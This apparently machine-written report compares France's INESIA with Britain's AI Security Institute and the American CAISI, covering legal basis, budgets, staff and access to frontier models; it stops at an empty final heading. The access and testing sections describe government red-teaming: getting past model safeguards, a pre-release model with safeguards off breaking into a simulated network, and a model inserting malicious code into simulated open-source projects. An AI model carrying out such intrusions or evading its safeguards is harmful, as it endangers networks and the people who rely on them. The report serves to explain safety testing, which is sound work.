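# France's INESIA compared with the UK AI Security Institute and the US CAISI

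## How the three institutes are set up and what the law lets them do

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and develops better ways of testing them, so that the state doesn't have to rely on developers' claims about what their products can do. Its basic tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or how well its safeguards hold. Most evaluations focus on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Unlike a regulator, which writes or enforces rules, an institute of this kind mostly produces evidence, and it usually has to ask a developer for access because it has no right to demand it. The British government created the first one in November 2023, around the AI summit at Bletchley Park, out of a taskforce it had set up earlier that year. The United States announced its own in the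 same week. The Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, counted Singapore as a third before the end of the year and complained that France was now late.

France launched the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) on 31 January 2025 as a network of four existing public bodies. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the Commerce Department. In staffing and management, AISI and CAISI are standalone institutes and INESIA is a network, as they are commonly described. Those labels are rather misleading about law, because none of the three is a legal person, has its own statute, or can force a developer to do anything.

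### From a two-body centre to a four-body network

Institut Montaigne had proposed a body with a wider role than INESIA's. Its French AI Authority would have evaluated the performance and risks of the most advanced systems and helped AI companies manage those risks, starting with an evaluation centre that would open in 2024. The government's plan that year appeared to include only this first step, an evaluation centre run jointly by the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. In May 2024 France also endorsed the Seoul Declaration on safe, innovative and inclusive AI. In November, two months before INESIA was created, it joined the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which met for the first time in San Francisco.

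By then, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a technical team that works for digital regulators, had joined Inria and LNE in the plan, and two central government offices had taken the lead. Clara Chappaz, then the minister responsible for AI, inaugurated the institute ten days before the Paris AI summit opened. The government's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025) calls the institute a first in Europe, which is true only if the UK is excluded.

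One of the two lead offices is the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which works under the prime minister and coordinates security policy across ministries. The other is the economy ministry's Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), which normally handles industrial policy, including the growth of French technology firms. The SGDSN's involvement is probably the biggest change from the 2024 plan, because a centre under Inria and LNE alone would have been a scientific and measurement project. LNE (2025) put national security first among the new institute's purposes and public trust second, and listed three missions: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation.

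The member bodies bring quite different trades to this:

- ANSSI protects the state's networks and oversees the security of critical infrastructure. It is itself part of the SGDSN.
- Inria does research, and in INESIA it is the natural home for the question of how to evaluate a model at all.
- LNE measures things against standards. By its own count it has worked on AI for more than 15 years and carried out over 1,500 evaluations, on systems for language, image processing and robotics. Most of that experience therefore predates today's frontier models.
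- PEReN is a small group of data scientists that the government founded in 2020 to give regulators technical help with digital platforms. The DGE houses it.

### Who can act in INESIA's name

According to Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*, which relays the economy ministry's announcement, the government joined the four bodies "without creating a new legal structure". Only a legal person can employ staff or enter into a contract, and INESIA is not one, so another entity has to hire its evaluators and sign any agreement with a developer.

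INESIA's four members differ in legal status. Inria and LNE are public establishments with legal personality, so each can recruit, buy equipment and sign contracts on its own account. ANSSI and PEReN are state services and contract in the state's name. ANSSI reports to the SGDSN, and PEReN sits administratively inside the DGE, so each of the two lead offices has fairly direct authority over one member. The state has less control over Inria and LNE. Ministries supervise them through board seats and multi-year contracts, and neither the SGDSN nor the DGE can tell an Inria researcher what to test. The two offices can set a common programme for INESIA, but carrying it out requires the agreement of the four members' heads, each of whom has another job.

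INESIA's members also published under their own names, at least at first. On 7 February 2025, one week after the launch, ANSSI presented a paper on the cyber risks of AI systems. It had 19 foreign co-signatories and five French ones, including Inria, LNE and PEReN. All four members of INESIA had therefore signed the paper, each in its own name. This is weak evidence on its own, since the paper must have been in preparation well before INESIA existed, but the practice continued. In September 2026 Inria launched a €13.5 million research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI systems. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, places the programme under Inria's own mission as a programme agency and under France 2030, the state investment plan that, according to LNE, also supports INESIA.

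*La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (Boursorama, 2026) reports that INESIA published its first batch of work on 7 December 2026, and that the government presented the institute's expertise as a way for France to have influence in AI safety while it trails far behind the United States and China in building models. INESIA's members can publish under its name without it having legal personality, as long as they agree on what to publish.

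### In what sense AISI and CAISI are standalone

AISI is a unit of the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. CAISI is an office within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, which is part of the Commerce Department. Neither is a separate legal person, and their parent bodies employ the staff and enter into contracts. INESIA was also set up without a new legal structure, so any criticism of it on that ground applies to AISI and CAISI too.

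AISI and CAISI do each have a single management. Each has, or should have, one director, staff who work only for that director, and money that Parliament or Congress gives its parent body for this purpose. The director can move staff from one model to another without negotiating with a second agency. This is what makes the institutes "standalone", and the advantage is more practical than legal.

AISI also has little protection from its own government. It rests on a ministerial decision, so a minister could rename it, give it other tasks or merge it into another body without a vote in Parliament. The change from "Safety" to "Security" in its name in February 2025 needed no legislation. INESIA also rests on a government decision, but its members are more secure. ANSSI and PEReN exist by decree, and Inria and LNE have their own founding texts, so all four would continue if a future government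 dropped INESIA.

The American office has had the most eventful history of the three. The Commerce Department set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to help carry out President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The institute survived, which suggests that its existence had never depended on the order, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for artificial intelligence, and the new name was part of a wider change of vocabulary. NIST's main web page on AI, *Super intelligence* (online since 2017), now uses the term for all of the agency's AI work, from research to standards.

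### The bill to put CAISI into law

Congress has funded CAISI but has not established it by law. A bill by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, would do so. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would keep the office within the Commerce Department's standards agency and name it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The administration picked a different name in the autumn, which suggests that it was acting on its own authority and not waiting for Congress.

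The vote was unanimous partly because the committee put off hard questions about funding and hiring. The bill would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal years 2027 to 2032, twice what Congress appropriated for 2026. An authorization only permits spending, and Congress has to supply the money through a separate appropriation. Obernolte called that sum insufficient for the centre's responsibilities and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it. He also offered and withdrew an amendment to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported more money too, but did not want the figure to endanger the bill's later progress.

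After the committee vote, the bill still needed to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president. Obernolte expected to have a better idea of the right amount only when the bill was ready for the floor. CAISI could also be written into law through a broader AI framework drafted by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. That framework is much more contentious because it also covers frontier model safety and would preempt many state AI laws. If the sponsors tie CAISI's statute to it, the easy consensus of June may do little to help the statute pass.

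### Who CAISI's staff answer to

CAISI is easy to move because it has no statute. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) relays an account from the news site The Information, dated 12 October. A White House official told the site that the administration planned to transfer three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A senior Commerce official added that Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to co-manage the centre.

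The Associated Press followed on 8 November with *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a story by Garance Burke carried by ABC News. Two former government officials, who asked for anonymity to protect current staff, said that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story also reports that the government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Since then the head of NIST has also served as acting director, which seems inconsistent with the story's description of CAISI as an "independent division" of the Commerce Department. Lutnick's invitation to the White House officials would also have gone out around April, though neither report connects it to the director's hiring and firing.

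The accounts differ on how formal the arrangement is. The Information's sources described a planned transfer with named superiors, while the AP's described an informal request. All of the sources are anonymous, but one was in the White House, one was in the Commerce Department and two had left government. They agree on the main point, so it seems safe to believe that the White House has become directly involved in running CAISI. The White House did not deny this. Reuters could not immediately reach it or the Commerce Department in October. In November the White House did not answer the AP's specific questions and instead sent a statement saying that the president had formally established a "Super Intelligence Force", had commissioned a report on risks from his council of science advisers, and would ensure continued American leadership.

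Critics told the AP that they feared political influence over decisions on matters like cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that officials might alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could be right. INESIA has been comparably close to the head of government since its first day, because the SGDSN works for the prime minister. That link was a public part of INESIA's design, whereas the public learned of CAISI's from unnamed officials.

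### What each can compel

None of the three institutes can delay a release, impose a fine or order a developer to hand over a model. When the British government founded AISI, it said the institute would not be a regulator. INESIA's third mission is to support regulators, but it is not one itself. Its members have some legal powers of their own, such as ANSSI's over critical infrastructure, but none lets them decide whether a company may release a frontier model.

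The United States came closest to forcing developers to cooperate, but the institute itself did not hold that power. Biden's 2023 order told the Commerce Department to require developers of the largest models to report on their training runs and safety test results. That requirement ended when Trump revoked the order. The rest of the American arrangement was voluntary from the start. Under Biden, according to the AP, leading companies agreed to share details of their models with the new institute. In September 2026 Trump asked them for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and by early November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

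The EU AI Act gives the European Commission the exclusive power to enforce the Act's rules for providers of general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. The rules apply to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters. They are strictest for models with "systemic risk", and any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations is presumed to be one. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

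| | INESIA | AISI | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Network under the SGDSN and DGE | UK science and technology ministry | NIST, in the Commerce Department | European Commission |
| Legal basis | Government decision | Ministerial decision | Departmental decision; bill in Congress | Commission decision and EU AI Act |
| Can demand documents or access to a model | No | No | No | Yes |
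| Can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |
| Can fine a developer | No | No | No | Yes, through the Commission |

The Commission can first request documents and information from a provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if there is a systemic risk to investigate, the AI Office can evaluate the model, and the Commission can demand access for that purpose, including to source code. The Commission can then require the provider to comply with the rules or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines for providers of general-purpose models go up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers. Providers do not need a licence before releasing a model. They must notify the Commission within two weeks once a model meets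 the threshold for systemic risk, but they do not have to wait for an answer.

France therefore cannot give INESIA these powers by passing a law of its own, as Britain could for AISI or Congress for CAISI. National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on particular uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants, and INESIA's members can help them do so. The only way for those members to test the models themselves is through the Commission, which the Act allows to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. Specialists from Inria or LNE could in principle be among them. They would then test the model under the Commission's authority, with a right of access that no French body has.

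## Money and staff

AISI is by far the best funded of the three institutes, with a budget of £66 million (about €76 million) a year in 2025. Congress gave CAISI up to $10 million (about €9 million) for fiscal 2026. INESIA has no published budget. The clearest figure for French spending on AI evaluation is Inria's €13.5 million research programme, which probably comes to between €3 million and €5 million a year. Staff numbers are harder to compare, because INESIA's experts work for its member bodies and mostly do other work.

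### AISI

In 2025, AISI's own website listed £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. The money covers the whole institute, including grants to outside researchers, so not all of it pays for testing models.

AISI's job adverts that year offered technical staff roughly £65,000 to £145,000 (€75,000 to €167,000), depending on experience. The top of that range is very high for the British civil service, but well below what a frontier lab pays a senior researcher. AISI had to build its team almost from nothing in 2023, and it recruits from the same small pool as the labs.

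AISI also has priority access to Britain's public AI supercomputers, part of a programme that the government valued at over £1.5 billion. That sum shouldn't be added to AISI's budget, because it is the price of machines that AISI shares with many other researchers.

### CAISI

The $10 million that Roll Call reports for CAISI is a ceiling, so NIST could spend less. The $20 million a year in the House bill would be about €17 million. The $100 million in Obernolte's withdrawn amendment would have been about €86 million, slightly more than AISI has.

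CAISI doesn't seem to have a current public headcount, but its $10 million appropriation allows a rough estimate of the maximum. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year with benefits and overheads, which is a guess, that would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The real number could be higher if NIST lends the centre staff paid from other funds.

### INESIA

The French government does not appear to have published a budget line for INESIA, named a director or announced any posts. AISI and CAISI have money set aside for them even though, like INESIA, they aren't legal persons, so France could have funded INESIA the same way but chose not to.

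An INESIA budget line would most naturally appear in the SGDSN's budget. *Direction de l'action du gouvernement* (Cadic and Vallet, 2025), a French Senate opinion on the 2026 budget bill, breaks that budget down by service but has no line for INESIA. It lists ANSSI; the operator of the state's classified networks; Viginum, which tracks foreign manipulation online; and a remainder.

The government presented the 2027 budget bill on 1 October 2026. Boero (2026), in *Tous les politiques aiment parler d'IA*, found no article on AI in it and no clear trace of the €655 million for AI that Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu had promised in June. INESIA might not have received much of that money anyway. According to Xinhua's *Le gouvernement français annonce 655 millions d'euros supplémentaires pour l'IA* (2026), Lecornu said it would support infrastructure, computing capacity, research, companies and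 industrial sectors. Research could include evaluation, but most of the list is about building and using AI.

Boero also mentions ARIANE, a new authority for digital technology and AI that is easy to confuse with INESIA. Vincent Strubel, ANSSI's director general, told members of parliament in May 2026 that the reform concerns how the state manages its own digital systems (Assemblée nationale, *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Vincent Strubel*, 2026). ARIANE's funding is therefore not for testing frontier models.

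In practice, INESIA's members fund its work by paying their own staff out of their ordinary budgets, and France 2030 adds money for particular projects. Inria's *French Program Agency for Digital Science and Technology* (2025) describes France 2030 as a €54 billion plan over five years. The state has put Inria in charge of the agency that steers national research programmes in digital technology, so the new programme on AI evaluation belongs to Inria.

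LaLIST's notice of that programme, published on 1 October 2026, gives no duration, so any annual figure depends on an assumed length. Funding would average €3.4 million a year over four years, a common length for a research programme, €4.5 million over three years, or €2.7 million over five.

It seems fair to count this as French public money for AI evaluation, because the programme is about the safety and reliability of AI systems, which is INESIA's subject, and one of INESIA's members runs it. But it would be wrong to call it INESIA's budget or to assume that INESIA's leaders can decide how to spend it. The notice doesn't mention INESIA, and a programme agency brings in outside partners, so some of the money may go to university teams unconnected to INESIA.

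### The three budgets in euros

The table uses round exchange rates of €1.15 to the pound and €0.86 to the dollar, and spreads the Inria programme over four years. The last two columns show the effect of adding the SGDSN's whole budget to the French figure.

| | Money for AI evaluation, € million a year | Rank | With the SGDSN's budget wrongly added | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (£66 million, 2025) | 76 | 1 | 76 | 2 |
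| CAISI (up to $10 million, fiscal 2026) | 8.6 | 2 | 8.6 | 3 |
| INESIA (Inria's programme, €13.5 million in total) | 3.4 | 3 | 321 | 1 |

AISI has about nine times as much money as CAISI and 22 times as much as the French programme on the narrow count. France ranks first instead of last on the wrong count, with four times as much as AISI.

The SGDSN's budget is easily mistaken for INESIA's because the SGDSN co-steers INESIA and publishes its budget. The 2026 budget bill gave the SGDSN €318 million in payment credits, the amount the state may pay out during the year. According to Cadic and Vallet, about €104 million of this was planned for pay across all the SGDSN's services, €27 million for ANSSI's expenses other than pay, €29 million for the classified networks and €3 million for Viginum. The remaining €155 million or so covered the rest of the SGDSN, including technical capabilities that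 several ministries share. Some ANSSI staff work on AI, so a small part of the €318 million pays for evaluation, but the budget doesn't list that part separately.

Counting even part of the €318 million can distort the ranking. ANSSI's €27 million alone would put France well ahead of CAISI, though nearly all of that money is for defending networks. Treating Inria's €13.5 million as an annual budget would also put France ahead of CAISI, but France would lead only if Inria spent the whole sum within about 19 months.

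A comparison that counts parent bodies is fair only if it does so for all three countries. AISI's ministry has a budget of more than £10 billion, most of it for research, and NIST has more than $1 billion. On that basis the order is again Britain, the United States and France, although the totals are almost no guide to spending on AI evaluation.

The narrow count is also biased, because it leaves out the salaries of French public servants who already work on evaluation. If each of them costs €100,000 a year with overheads, France would need about 50 full-time specialists, on top of the Inria programme, to match CAISI's maximum budget. Four organisations could plausibly have that many between them, so it is uncertain whether France or the US ranks second. Matching AISI would take more than 700 specialists, which is more than ANSSI's entire staff, so the UK leads however the French salaries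 are counted.

### What shared staff means in practice

The main advantage of shared staff is that INESIA had experts on its first day. According to Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its AI programme leaders, Inria had worked on these topics with LNE, PEReN and ANSSI for more than a year before the launch, under agreements with each that were already several years old. PEReN, for example, was working with an Inria project called RegalIA. INESIA's evaluators already had jobs, colleagues and equipment. A new standalone institute would have spent much of its first year hiring, competing with AI companies for the same people.

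The drawback is that these experts answer to other managers, who hired them for other reasons. If the SGDSN wanted ten cybersecurity specialists to spend three months on a new model, it could order ANSSI to provide them, but those ten would have to drop or postpone their other work.

Of INESIA's members, ANSSI has the best public figures on workload, and it has little spare capacity. Strubel told parliament in May 2026 that it had about 660 staff, fewer than some of its European counterparts. They handle around 1,360 incidents a year. About ten reports arrive every day, and roughly four turn out to be real incidents that need closer work. False alarms also take up staff time, because staff have to investigate a hacker's claim to have stolen data before they can dismiss it. Strubel said 60% of such claims in 2025 were bluffs.

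The largest incident response that Strubel described took 2,500 person-days, equivalent to 20 people working full time for six months. A team of that size could do a lot of model testing. But when both need the same staff, incident response will probably take priority over AI evaluation, because no government will leave an intruder in a sensitive network so that an evaluation can finish on time.

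ANSSI can't keep up with its existing inspection work either. It can carry out about 50 security audits a year, while France has some 300 operators of vital infrastructure and thousands of systems that might need one. The EU's NIS 2 directive, which sets cybersecurity rules for a much wider range of organisations, will eventually leave ANSSI with about 20,000 entities to supervise. According to Cadic and Vallet, its new inspection and supervision team had the equivalent of five full-time staff in July 2025.

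The state has added staff slowly. ANSSI had 656 posts at the start of 2025, and the 2026 budget bill raised this by less than 2%, to 668. Its non-pay budget stayed flat. In 2025 the SGDSN didn't have enough money to pay its existing staff for the full year and needed another €5 million. Little had changed by 3 December 2026, two months after the government presented its 2027 budget. La Lettre's *Cyber : le compte-gouttes des créations de postes* (2026) reported that new cybersecurity posts were being created only a few at a time, despite Lecornu's plan to strengthen state services after a year of serious intrusions. If the government is this slow to hire for a problem that has embarrassed it in public, it seems unlikely to create many posts for AI evaluation.

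Demand for ANSSI's opinion on AI is nevertheless growing. La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026) reported in August that ANSSI was getting many requests to assess products and systems that contain AI, and that it had issued a tender for an outside opinion on its approach to future evaluations. The agency may lack the specialists to check the method itself, or it may be following ordinary good practice, since outside review is useful for any new testing method and AI evaluation has few settled ones. Either way, ANSSI was still working out how to do these evaluations a year and a half after INESIA's launch. Assessing products that contain AI is also a different job from testing a frontier model, and both will need the same people.

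ANSSI has dealt with a shortage like this before. Since 2014 it has approved private firms to carry out security audits, so the number of audits doesn't depend only on its own staff. It could do the same for AI evaluations and keep its own specialists for the most sensitive cases. It would first need a method it trusts enough to require of other evaluators, and the August tender looks like a step towards one.

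## Access to frontier models and what each institute tests

The value of an evaluation depends heavily on which version of a model the evaluator can test. AISI and CAISI have both tested unreleased American models, and versions without safeguards, under voluntary agreements with the developers. INESIA doesn't appear to have a public agreement with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Mistral. Its members can use the models that anyone can buy or download, so their access to the strongest American models is fairly shallow.

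### Five levels of access

- **The public product.** The evaluator uses the same chatbot as everyone else. This is the right way to find out what ordinary users get, but the developer can change the model, its filters or its hidden instructions at any time.
- **A developer interface.** The evaluator can send thousands of questions automatically and connect the model to software tools, so that it works as an agent. The safeguards stay on, and the developer may block an account that keeps asking about hacking.
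- **The model before release.** The developer lends the model to the evaluator early enough to fix a problem or delay the launch.
- **The model without safeguards.** Safeguards are the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests. While they are on, a failed test could mean that the model can't do the task or only that it won't.
- **The weights.** These are the numbers that a model learns in training. With them, an evaluator can run the model on its own machines, retrain it and study its internal workings.

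The levels of access can't be ranked in a single order, because timing and depth are separate. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets the deepest access, but criminals get it on the same day and the developer can't take the model back. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model through an interface sees less of it, but early enough that the findings can still lead to changes.

| | INESIA | AISI | CAISI |
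|---|---|---|---|
| Public product and developer interface | Yes, like any customer | Yes | Yes |
| Model before release | No public agreement | Yes | Yes |
| Model without safeguards | Open-weight models only | Yes | Yes |
| Weights | Open-weight models | Open-weight models; no others publicly known | Open-weight models; no others publicly known |
| Basis for special access | None public | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements and a presidential request |

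### AISI's access and the Zero Energy test

At the Bletchley summit in 2023, leading developers agreed in principle that governments could test their models before release. The British government later signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The memoranda are statements of intent, so a company that stopped cooperating would not be breaking the law.

On 1 December 2026, AISI published an example of the testing this arrangement allows. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off from 10 to 13 November, a few days before OpenAI launched the model. AISI ran the same test on two older OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol.

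The test took place on a cyber range, a simulated computer network that a model can attack without touching any real system. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier range, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). That range represented a small, weakly defended company, and AISI had deliberately left a way into its network. The new range, called Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. AISI's cyber team writes in the technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), that the test was meant to find out whether a model can discover and use a route into such a network on its own.

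| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

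The conditions favoured the models because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave them more initial access than AISI had intended. The public version, with safeguards on, might well refuse the task. A company therefore can't use the result to estimate how likely a criminal with an ordinary account is to break into its network. The result is still strong evidence of a jump in ability, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on the same range.

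AISI also concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A government check on a company's rating is useful, but this one would be more convincing if AISI had also published cases where it disagreed, because an institute that depends on a developer's goodwill has some reason to avoid disagreeing in public.

The 23 successful runs used only about $7,000 (€6,000) of model time in total, if the median costs are a fair guide. Building the range cost more, but France probably has the skills to build one, because ANSSI is the French counterpart of the National Cyber Security Centre. Getting the right version of the model would be harder. If ANSSI ran the public GPT-6.2 Astra on its own range and the model failed, it couldn't be sure whether the network's defences or OpenAI's safeguards had stopped the attack.

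### CAISI's access and Washington's control

CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to their major new models before and after release. Later that year it used this access to test Anthropic's updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 jointly with AISI. The cooperation continued under President Trump. In 2025 Anthropic let both institutes test versions of Claude with full, partial and no safeguards, and CAISI found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI then fixed. CAISI has therefore had about the same level of access as AISI.

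In 2026, the White House used an executive order to ask developers for previews of new models, and a voluntary framework followed in August. The administration hasn't published the framework, so outsiders can't check how early the government gets a model, which version it gets, or what happens if the tests go badly.

The US government has also tried to decide who else gets access. *Washington interdit Mythos 5* (FW.MEDIA, 2026) reports that on 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to immediately suspend access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Washington refuse qu’Anthropic et OpenAI soumettent leurs derniers modèles d'IA* (Saillofest, 2026) reports that in late September the government refused to let Anthropic and OpenAI submit their latest models for independent evaluation, and that the government was to have access first.

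Neither decision permanently excluded foreign evaluators. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5 by September, and AISI had access to the unreleased GPT-6.2 Astra less than seven weeks after the reported refusal. Perhaps the refusal never covered AISI, or the US government made an exception for a close ally. In either case, a foreign institute that wants early access to an American model now has to consider the US government as well as the developer. INESIA would probably need the consent of both.

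CAISI reportedly stopped issuing public reports in June 2026. If so, the United States may have the earliest access to frontier models of any government, but the public learns very little from it. A French hospital or bank that wants a government assessment of GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability can read AISI's but has nothing comparable from CAISI.

### Other routes open to France

The simplest route is to test open-weight models, which requires no agreement with anyone. *Si Washington coupe le robinet, on fait quoi ?* (Rakt, 2026) reported on 1 November that the French company Mistral had published the weights of Mistral Large 4, its most advanced model. Rakt describes the model as particularly good at coding and as a way for France to find and repair software flaws while relying less on American or Chinese technology. INESIA's members can run it on French machines, remove its safeguards and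 repeat tests as often as they like, and no foreign government can cut off their access.

That makes Mistral Large 4 a good model for developing testing methods, but a less useful guide to the most dangerous abilities, which tend to appear first in closed models from American companies. INESIA would also have learned more by testing it before Mistral published the weights, when Mistral could still have held them back. A pre-release agreement with Mistral looks like the easiest for France to get, because the company is in Paris and doesn't need the US government's permission.

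France can also test models jointly with other institutes. It has taken part in exercises run by the international network it joined in 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One exercise, published in June 2025, tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, including French. Safeguards were often somewhat weaker outside English. Another, in July 2025, tested AI agents, with one strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and a second on cybersecurity. The main aim was to compare methods, because teams that run the same test in different languages or on different equipment can get different results and need to know why. The language exercise used models that anyone could download, so it gave the French participants experience but no special access.

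Inria also has a direct partnership with AISI to advance AI safety research, described in AISI's *Announcing the UK and France AI Research Institutes’ collaboration*. It dates from February 2024, almost a year before INESIA existed, and is probably more useful for sharing methods than for getting access to models. A developer that lends AISI an unreleased model without safeguards is unlikely to let AISI pass it on to a third party. The two institutes could still design tests together, and AISI could run them on models that Inria can't access. AISI has also made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use, so French and British evaluators can share tests without sharing models.

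ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra by September 2026. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) says the talks with Anthropic took five months, so they must have begun around April, when AISI published its results on Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 had existed for about three months or more by the time ENISA was testing it. Gouin-Peyrot (2026), in *L'agence de cybersécurité européenne teste les "dangereux" Claude Mythos 5*, also describes the access as late and says the EU wanted to improve its own security.

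ENISA seems to have got access for these tests much as AISI does, by asking for it, though more slowly. *ENISA teste Mythos 5 et GPT‑6 Astra, premiers contrôles AI Act* (Levy, 2026) presents the tests as the first checks under the EU AI Act. That seems doubtful, because the Act gives testing powers to the Commission, not ENISA, and an agency with a legal right to test Mythos 5 is unlikely to have needed five months of talks.

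France has a seat on ENISA's management board, so it may hear about the results, but the seat doesn't give French evaluators access to the model. They might get access through the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral have signed. The code normally requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to let qualified outside evaluators test it, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer has looked for evaluators early and found none. Inria or LNE could offer to do this work, but the developer would choose the evaluator and might prefer a private firm it already knows.

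### What the institutes choose to test

AISI concentrates on severe risks, such as cyberattacks, help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that escape human control. Before the Zero Energy results, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) described another AISI test, in which the model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source projects. Supply-chain attacks like these tamper with software that other programs depend on.

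AISI also tests safeguards by trying to get past them. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025, AISI reported finding a way around the safeguards of every system it had tested, though this was getting harder. For one kind of biological misuse, the time its experts needed rose from ten minutes to more than seven hours between two models released six months apart. Such results help developers see where extra work on safeguards is effective. The testing depends on close cooperation with developers, because an outsider who tried the same thing through a normal account could soon lose access.

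CAISI covers some of the same risks, but its published work is more openly about national advantage. When Lutnick set it up in 2025, he told it to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to resist foreign rules that would burden American companies. Its best-known report, published that autumn, compared models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with American ones. When CAISI used a common technique for getting past safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloadable weights on its own servers, so it didn't need the company's help, and INESIA could already do the same kind of study. CAISI's other main job is standards, which fits its place in NIST, and in February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

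The French programme is broader and less focused on catastrophic risks. Of INESIA's three missions, reliability is closest to LNE's usual work, and support for regulation is closest to PEReN's. ANSSI covers security, and much of the demand that La Lettre reported in that area is for checks on products that contain AI.

INESIA is linked to France's work on information manipulation through the SGDSN, which steers both INESIA and Viginum. The national strategy on this puts the SGDSN in charge of coordination, relies on Viginum for analysis, and calls for AI services to help protect public debate. Viginum isn't a member of INESIA, but how to detect AI-generated text and images is also a question for INESIA's members.

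INESIA's weak access matters less because of this choice of subjects. To find out whether a speech recognition system works for people with regional accents, LNE should test the product people use. A regulator that suspects a chatbot of breaking the law also needs evidence about the public version. Early access and the ability to remove safeguards matter mainly for securing advanced models, the mission where INESIA overlaps most with AISI and CAISI and is furthest behind them.

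The most concrete French research plan for the next few years seems to be Inria's new programme, which LaLIST describes as a scientific roadmap for AI evaluation and security, wording that nearly matches INESIA's full name. The plan probably gives a fair idea of the research Inria will bring to the network, but it isn't a guide to the priorities of the other three members, least of all ANSSI's.

INESIA's published record is very short. AISI released its first test results on leading models in May 2024, about six months after it opened. INESIA's first publications, which Boursorama reported on 7 December 2026, came 22 months after it opened and six days after the Zero Energy results.

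## What the French design can and cannot do

INESIA's network design works well when one member can do a job alone, because that member already has the experts, but badly when a job needs several members at once or a quick agreement with a developer. A standalone French institute would share INESIA's other main weaknesses. France spends little on AI evaluation, EU law gives the enforcement powers to the Commission, and the developers of the most capable models are American.

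Few outsiders have assessed INESIA. Praise comes mostly from the government and its member bodies, and no prominent critic seems to have published a detailed case against the design. Most of the seemingly relevant criticism predates INESIA or is about French AI policy as a whole or safety institutes in general.

### What commentators have said

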